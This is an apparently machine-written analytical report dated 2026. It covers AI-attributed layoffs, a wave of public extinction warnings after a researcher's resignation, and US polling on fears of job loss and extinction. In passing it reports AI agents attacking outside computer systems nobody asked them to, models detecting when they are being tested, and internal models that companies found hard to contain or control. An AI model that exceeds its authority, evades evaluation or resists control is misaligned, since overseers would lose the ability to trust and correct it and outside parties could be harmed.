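Companies sometimes have reasons to keep quiet about AI too. Under Montefiore's new union contract, the hospital would have to meet union leaders if it replaced nurses with AI. New York State added a question about automation to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs, and Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked the box. Some of them had talked about AI to investors, so what companies say about it depends on their audience. A company that ticks the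 box invites questions from regulators and doesn't win over investors, so the blank boxes don't prove that AI played no part in the layoffs.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible standard from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work AI will change. Klarna's claim was fairly good by that standard, since the company named customer service and gave a number, but it was still too optimistic. Visa's statement that AI would reshape work is much harder to check.

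By November the companies naming AI included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", Challenger said in remarks reprinted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. Unlike technology companies, insurers had not tripled their staff during the pandemic and are not building data centres, so the two best alternative explanations for the cuts are weaker for them. One month is too little evidence, but if insurers and manufacturers keep announcing such cuts through 2027, the theory that companies are using AI as an excuse will become hard to defend.

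### What firms tell researchers

*Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by economists from universities and central banks, reported on surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The surveys were confidential, so the executives had no reason to use their answers to impress investors. About 70% of firms were using AI, but more than 80% said it had made no difference to their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

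The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. A 0.7% reduction across all US employment would be about 1.1 million jobs, roughly as many as the country had been adding every 17 months. Employees in a companion survey expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%, though executives are the ones who decide.

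Neither group has much of a track record in forecasting this, and executives who used AI themselves did so for only about an hour and a half a week. They also answered before the models of late 2026 existed. Still, 0.7% in three years is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

Research at central banks also points to small overall effects on employment and trouble for beginners. Economists at the European Central Bank found that euro-area firms making heavy use of AI were slightly more likely than others to be hiring. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may simply be more likely to buy new technology, but it does count against the idea that adoption leads directly to layoffs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that pay in computer systems design had risen faster than the national average since 2022 while employment there fell. AI could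 explain this if it does the work of beginners and makes experienced people more valuable. But average pay would also rise if firms stopped hiring juniors for any reason, because fewer of the remaining workers would be on low pay.

American output per hour grew by a little over 2% in 2025, faster than in most of the 2010s. This could be because of AI, or because firms nervous about interest rates got more out of their existing staff, so the productivity figures don't settle whether AI is behind the layoffs.

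### Anthropic's study of observed use

The exposure scores economists used in 2023 describe what AI could do. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure of what people were using it for. They started with the tasks a language model could in theory speed up and checked which ones appeared in work-related use of Claude. They gave more weight to uses where Claude did the whole task than to uses where it helped a person do it.

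In computer and mathematical jobs, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks, but observed use covered 33%. Programmers were the most exposed occupation, followed by customer-service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had jobs whose tasks hardly appeared in the usage data.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's household survey to compare unemployment in the most exposed occupations with unemployment among people whose jobs had no observed exposure. They found no systematic rise in the gap since ChatGPT's release. Their method would have detected a large shock, such as a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but could easily miss a small one.

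Workers aged 22 to 25, however, started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that only just reached statistical significance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) was right to call the evidence tentative. The finding agrees with the ADP payroll records, which are a separate source, and this makes both results more believable. Anthropic has a commercial reason to play the effect down, because it sells AI, and a reputational reason to play it up, because its chief executive predicted mass unemployment. The null result on unemployment and the weak result on hiring don't serve either interest very well.

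### What economists disagree about

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, said in June 2026 that there was no evidence of AI killing jobs. The May payroll figures supported his view. Revell (2026) reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI that month, while the government's first estimate was that payrolls had grown by 172,000. A month later, the *New York Times* quoted economists who did see a threat to jobs.

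These positions are closer than they sound, because Slok was describing what has happened so far and a threat concerns what may happen next. He is right about total employment, but "no evidence" goes too far. Freelance writers lost work soon after ChatGPT came out, and payroll data show that young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind. The payroll data are still evidence, although some economists doubt that AI caused the gap.

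Employment by sector is a little more informative than the national total. Financial activities, much of which is office work, has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, while manufacturing has gained 117,000 since December 2025. Challenger described the new demand for labour as "work that happens on a floor rather than a screen". This pattern is what one would expect if AI were having a modest effect, but it isn't proof, because banks also have reason to cut jobs when borrowing is expensive.

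People disagree mainly about how much the past few years can reveal about the next few. Those who expect AI to spread like earlier office technology see three quiet years as the start of a slow adjustment. Others think the systems of 2026 are different in kind and give those years little weight, because hardly any of the evidence is about those systems.

### Why weak effects may not last

The second group's strongest evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, publisher of the 2023 extinction statement, built with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, building designs and small games, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on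 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for the best models of a few months earlier, according to Anthropic's results.

A jump like that can affect employment more than the gradual progress before it. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and having an AI try it first costs $70, mostly for someone's time checking the result. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first costs an average of $655 ($70 plus 97.5% of $600), which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, the average is about $422. The break-even success rate is just under 12%. Below that rate, a sensible client doesn't use AI, and employment data would show no effect however fast the technology was improving. Above it, the client tries the AI first, and at 41.3% about four projects in ten no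 longer go to a person.

The index covers only the self-contained projects that freelancers sell, and most employees' jobs are messier, as the radiologists' case showed. Cheaper animation may also lead people to order more of it. So 41.3% is not the share of remote jobs that AI can take over. But a sixteenfold rise in about a year makes it hard to remain confident in averages from 2024.

Even if the new systems do replace people, the job losses will take time to appear in the statistics. A company has to learn what a new model can do, test it, get it past lawyers and security staff, and reorganize the work around it. If it then needs fewer people, it may shrink by not replacing those who leave. Procter & Gamble has given itself until 2030. Some companies will move faster, and Dorsey predicted in February that most would reach his conclusion within a year, but Block is unusual in having a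 founder with the power to halve its staff quickly.

The data also lag. The government's November figures cover the week or pay period containing 12 November, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The ADP records end in June 2026 and the Danish records in December 2024. First estimates can be badly wrong too. The government first reported that the United States had added 29,000 jobs in September, then raised the figure to 60,000, and in December cut it to 3,000. Each revision was larger than the AI-attributed cuts of any month except May. A loss of 20,000 jobs to AI that September would not have been visible in the total.

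There could be a large effect behind the lags or none at all, but people who expected mass unemployment can't cite them indefinitely. Any change should appear in hiring before it appears in unemployment, and young people are the most sensitive group. American employers hire most new graduates in early summer, so the class of 2027 will be the first to look for work after companies have had some months to try the models of late 2026.

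## How extinction warnings reached a mass audience in September 2026

American employers blamed AI for few job cuts in September 2026, and that month's public argument about AI, which began with a resignation, was mostly about extinction.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views within days, and the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put the count at 169 million by 13 September.

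Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the reactions to it. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later if the race went on. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes good test results harder to trust, much as Bostrom warned in 2014.

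### Hubinger's 10%

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he added, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

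Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", which Common Dreams quoted but Axios and The Next Web left out. The estimate of 10% over ten years described a danger from systems that nobody had built yet, so it doesn't mean a risk of about 1% a year starting now. The chance depends on what companies build and how carefully they do it. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

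The two researchers also referred to different periods. "By the end of the decade" means around 2030, while "within the next decade" means by 2036. Even paddo, who followed the posts closely, summarized Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade".

Researchers call such a number their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Specialists had used the term for years. Axios described an online panic as millions of people learned that experts routinely debated these odds. Geoffrey Hinton had given 10–20%, Elon Musk as much as 20%, and Amodei a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

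These numbers are hard to compare because people mean different things by "doom". Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive. Axios reported Hinton's 10–20% as a chance of extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the same range as a chance of catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate was unusually clear because it specified an outcome and a deadline. But it was one man's judgement about something that has never happened, and other researchers put the chance far lower or close to zero.

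Axios attributed the alarm partly to differences in how people interpret probabilities. A researcher may cite a 10% risk to express great uncertainty about a new technology, but few passengers would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety said it had a 10% chance of crashing. By 17 September the subject had reached The Ringer, a sports and pop-culture site, which published *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), a mock tournament of ways for the world to end.

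### Who agreed and who objected

Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better safety methods. If that happened, he said, "most people could die".

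Some supporters gave reasons other than extinction. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind researcher, said he had turned down jobs at AI companies because they were concentrating power. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said AI could go badly in several ways, and thought no single company or country could solve the problem.

Some objections concerned Coxon himself. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been there four months, which is still short, and he had not worked on safety. Neither fact weakens Hubinger's statement, because Hubinger worked on safety and ran a team.

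The security researcher Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous". A more specific criticism came from Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction*, who started from a standard formula:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what could be lost, which here is every human life. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage what is exposed. Benthall complained that the warnings were vague about the hazard, since "AI" can mean almost anything, and that more mundane harms were far more likely. He was right that the short posts described no mechanism. Researchers have described some elsewhere, as Hinton did in 2023 when he discussed systems that seek control, but people who saw only the posts could evaluate little besides the writers' standing.

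Fortune (2026) complained that the warning left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon had in fact suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but only a government could impose one.

### Why this warning spread

Insiders had resigned with similar warnings before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. Both had worked on safety, so if a resignation were enough to draw a mass audience, their posts should have spread at least as widely. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the figures exaggerate the audience for all three posts.

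Experts had stated the odds plainly before, in surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016. But it was unusual for a serving head of safety research to give a figure, set a deadline and say that his employer had no plan. Axios said this made the warning "vastly more explosive", and paddo credited the replies from colleagues for its reach.

The timing casts some doubt on that. An Associated Press report carried by PBS said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and The Next Web dated Hubinger's reply to the following day. If both are right, well over half the eventual views came before he replied or soon afterwards. His reply may have mattered more to journalists, who now had a named official to quote, than to the spread of the original post.

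There is better evidence for what alarmed people inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Over the summer, AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei gave the most serious of these attacks as one of two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of progress. His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

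This is first-hand evidence of the insiders' reasons, but it doesn't show that the public reacted to the same things. The July letter had more signatories and more senior ones, and came after an alarming incident, yet it caused no comparable panic. Few readers follow measures of AI progress, though many would have noticed better chatbots.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation was that Americans were already angry with the industry. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll did not think it was good to build data centres quickly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Axios also mentioned jobs and power bills as existing grievances.

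The anger is well documented, but its connection to Coxon's post is a commentator's judgement. People can resent a power bill without thinking about superintelligence. Many other things had also changed since Sharma's resignation, including the AI systems. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of 1,770 adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. This is a more direct sign that the audience was receptive to Coxon's warning.

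Luck may also explain a good deal. Lichtenberg cited the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because others are repeating it, and then repeat it themselves. Small accidents at the start, such as who shares a post first, can decide whether a cascade begins. Coxon had some early help, since the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, according to sceptics cited by paddo.

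A false claim can spread in a cascade as easily as a true one, so 169 million views are not evidence that the warning is right. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill recalled telling a room of students, as a prank, that a virus was spreading through their computers. They panicked, and he could not calm them down. The prank is a fair comparison for how fear spreads, but Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Coxon appears to believe in the danger and gave up money over it.

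### The share sale

Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing. Benthall also remarked on the post's timing. Critics had already made the charge of fear marketing in 2023.

Coxon answered the charge by pointing out that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in the same post, so the charge against him is weak. It is harder to dismiss in Hubinger's case because he still worked for Anthropic, though his public statement that the company had no plan for controlling its future products could have put investors off.

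Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That doesn't settle the matter, because companies selling shares in the United States must disclose serious risks, and after Hubinger's post, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left this one out. The warnings also brought the company political trouble, since President Trump was soon attacking Amodei by name.

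### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic first responded with a statement to CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei went much further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

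1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei accepted much of Coxon's diagnosis but not a ban, saying that pacing "does not mean halting". He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed an extra year or two would now be valuable because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

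Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and should not be trusted to police itself even if Amodei was sincere. A slowdown can favour the leader. If a rival is six months behind Anthropic and every company halves its pace, the rival needs twelve months to reach Anthropic's current level, so Anthropic has the better product for longer. Amodei presented a similar effect as an advantage of coordination, since companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

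Less than two months after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the model behind the jump on the Remote Labor Index. The release did not break a promise, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But outsiders cannot tell from the release whether the company had slowed down at all. By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, who might eventually be able to determine whether it had.

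### Trump's "hoax" and the White House accord

Politicians from both American parties took the warnings seriously. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Trump dismissed the warnings from the start. By 11 September he had said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). By 14 September he was calling the fear a "hoax" and saying the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the United States itself (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's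 imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). His main argument was that the US must not lose the AI race to China.

Trump nevertheless brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together on 29 September to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text on internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. He called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Trump ended the session when a reporter began to ask about the "hoax" remark.

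On the same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of every kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new usage is likely to confuse people, because researchers use the word for systems far more capable than humans, and members of Congress were trying to ban superintelligence in roughly that sense.

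### The bill to ban superintelligence

The week before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. The day after Coxon's posts, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey in which 68% of likely voters supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans. The firm must have done most or all of its interviews before the posts appeared.

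Sanders had previously focused mainly on jobs. In October 2025 his Senate staff published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In September 2026 he was quoting the AI industry's own fears for humanity. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, had won his primary partly by addressing voters' fears about data centres. After Coxon's posts, he called for a pause on both new AI models and data-centre construction. He argued that even a 5% chance of a released bioweapon, AI-backed authoritarian rule or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too high.

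Such alliances are easy to form around a pause, because people who worry about wages, electricity or extinction can all support one. But they might disagree about when to end it. Someone worried about extinction could accept a system that experts had shown to be controllable, but that system might be even better at replacing workers.

### Fears inside the companies in November

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the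 company might slow down or hold back. Axios gave no figure for "many", and readers can't check what unnamed employees say, but neither company denied the report in its reply.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

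Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But he thought the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. He also warned that the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous system.

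Congress had not passed the Sanders–Casar bill by 5 December, just after Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. Casar had already named a smaller goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. In his second essay, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent this same process, recursive self-improvement, from happening in full. To reconcile Casar's ban with Amodei's limits, the two would still have to agree on how much AI may contribute to its successors, given that it already writes most of the leading companies' code.

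## Whether one fear replaced the other in opinion polls

Fear of extinction has not replaced fear of job loss in American opinion polls. Worry about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024 and then recovered, and liberals are now much more worried than they were in 2023. Expectations of job losses stayed high throughout and rose in 2026. The two fears mostly did not move in opposite directions, as we would expect if one had replaced the other.

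### The same questions over time

The table shows four questions that pollsters asked more than once. The Pew figures come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the figures on jobs over ten years come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Where YouGov asked a question twice in a year, the table includes both results.

| Share of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
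|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) | | | 64% | | 71% |
| AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | | 46%, 43% | 36% | 37%, 43% | 45% |

All the 2026 figures date from before the September warnings.

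General concern about AI rose sharply only once, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT spread and the first wave of extinction warnings appeared during that period, and Pew did not mention jobs or extinction in its question, so the rise can't be attributed to either fear. The national figure has hardly changed since then.

Expectations of job losses depend little on how people feel about AI overall. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while the share expecting fewer jobs fell by only 2 points. Many people apparently came to see AI as less harmful but still expected it to take jobs. The share who say it does more harm than good has since risen to 39%.

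The extinction figures changed more. Concern was at 46% in April 2023 and 43% on 20 November, when YouGov (2023) repeated the question less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit. Concern therefore did not visibly rise after that year's most publicized warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's statement. MarketingProfs reported that the figure had fallen to 36% around the end of November 2024, though it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. It had returned to 45% by spring 2026, before Jacob Coxon became publicly known.

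YouGov's American series starts too late to show what happened when ChatGPT came out. Monmouth University's is a little more useful. The share of respondents worried about machines threatening the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and two months before the pause letter. The warnings of 2023 can't have caused that part of the growth.

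Fear of extinction came closest to replacing fear of job loss in spring 2025. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, while the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell. But three months is a short time, and a 6-point change is close to what chance alone can produce in samples of about a thousand. Views of AI were also getting worse in general. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

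The evidence on extinction also comes from a weaker kind of survey. Pew and Gallup recruit their panels at random, while YouGov's respondents sign themselves up. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) left out all such opt-in polls. It cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its own panel. Respondents who click without reading will inflate any alarming answer, so the true level of concern about extinction could be some way below 45%. The rises and falls are more trustworthy than the level, since every poll presumably had careless respondents.

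### Both fears in one questionnaire

In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 76% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human jobs and 45% about it ending the human race. Deepfakes and the loss of privacy each concerned more people than either. While 15% were not very or not at all concerned about jobs, 38% said the same about extinction. Another 8% answered "not sure" about jobs and 18% about extinction.

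These two totals mean that at least 21% of Americans had both fears. If 76 of every 100 people are concerned about jobs, 24 are not. Even if all 24 are among the 45 who are concerned about extinction, the other 21 must be concerned about both. So at least 47% of those concerned about extinction were also concerned about jobs. If the two fears were unrelated, about 34% of Americans would have had both.

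No one seems to have repeated that exact comparison in the autumn. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. At the end of September, 73% told the same pollster that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. These figures don't show that extinction had become the greater fear, because the first measures what people expect and the second measures how they feel. A retired person, for example, may be sure that jobs will disappear but not mind much.

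### The polls of September 2026

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within days of Coxon's resignation and just after Amodei published his call to slow down. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

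The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the result. That majority includes people who called the risk moderate, who are not obviously terrified, and without them the total is 37%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Still, 17% is a lot of people to be almost certain of something that most of the worried experts consider unlikely. Hubinger, whose post had alarmed so many people that week, put the chance above 10%. Some of the 17% may have meant that AI would almost certainly become able to destroy humanity, not that it would.

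CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also worried about jobs and hopeful about scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported the same combination of views in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September.

About half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, a suspicion critics had voiced since 2023. Trust in the companies does not explain this result. At the end of the month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies and that 74% had little or none. People who distrust these leaders can still find their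 warnings easier to believe than their reassurances, because the warnings seem to hurt the leaders themselves.

What people wanted done depended on the choices the pollster offered:

| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

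Nearly half of respondents chose a pause when a slowdown wasn't an option, but most people who wanted caution chose a slowdown when it was offered. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The public almost certainly wanted more caution, but the polls don't show majority support for a halt like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. But 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

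### Why 61% and 63% do not make a trend

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization. It ran from 9 to 15 May 2023, after Hinton left Google but before the Center for AI Safety's statement. Compared with Politico's 63%, this suggests that opinion shifted by only 2 points despite more than three years of AI progress and two waves of warnings.

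These two numbers can't establish that conclusion, though it may be roughly right. Reuters and Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some respondents agree with almost anything. Politico's pollster asked people to choose a level of risk. Counting only those who chose "significant" or "almost certain" gives 37%, which would turn a rise of 2 points since 2023 into a fall of 24. The answers don't show people at which risk levels would have agreed with the 2023 statement. A threat to civilization is also less than the destruction of humanity, since people could survive the collapse of their societies.

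Offering a middle answer has a similar effect. Roser noted that 37% said they were equally concerned and excited when Pew offered that option, and only 9% chose the positive answer in each of Pew's and Gallup's surveys. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported that 42% said good when ABC News and *The Washington Post* asked in October 2026 whether AI was good or bad for society. Putting those figures on one chart would make enthusiasm for AI appear to more than quadruple within months.

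### Liberals and conservatives

Comparing two groups within a poll is safer, because both answered the same question. Such comparisons show that Trump voters went from being more worried than the Democratic candidate's voters to being less worried. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

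According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end the human race rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, the 19-point rise among them adds nearly 5 points to the national total. Assuming concern among moderates has not changed since 2023, about half of all Americans would have been concerned in September 2026, the highest figure in the series.

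A similar gap opened on AI in general and on jobs. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). That left the parties about level. By June 2026, the shares were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were concerned about AI job loss, according to da Costa, in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. Democrats now express more of both fears, so one did not replace the other.

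Trump may explain some of the gap between the parties, but not all of it. He promoted AI, appeared with the heads of the companies and called fears of extinction a hoax. But Democrats' concern grew by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president, and the parties differed on extinction months before the "hoax" remark. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 1 March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology of any kind ending humanity. Education may explain part of the gap on jobs, because graduates lean Democratic and were the group most worried about job losses in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

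The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. The gap was 10 points in the Politico poll, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. When YouGov asked about AI's risks without naming one, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious, a gap of 24 points. As recently as October 2025, Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, found no statistically significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. Pew also found the parties level that year, so the division may be new and could still change.

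Trump has not persuaded his own supporters to give up the fear, at least not quickly. Public First was still interviewing people for its poll on 14 and 15 September, when his "hoax" remark was in the news. Three in five Trump voters in the poll saw at least a moderate risk.

### Adults under 30

Pew's national figure was 52% in 2023 and again in 2026, but that stability hides two large changes that cancelled out:

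| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 used to be the least worried age group and are now more worried than those aged 50 to 64.

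Jobs are probably a large part of the reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Gallup measured a faster rise, from 62% to 75% in one year. That same year, payroll data showed young workers in exposed occupations falling behind, and the press covered the finding widely.

But people don't seem to be judging only from their own prospects. In Gallup's data, the share of 45- to 59-year-olds expecting fewer jobs also rose, from 75% to 84%, although employment had fallen little or not at all for workers that age in exposed occupations. They may have been thinking of their children or of what they had seen in the news.

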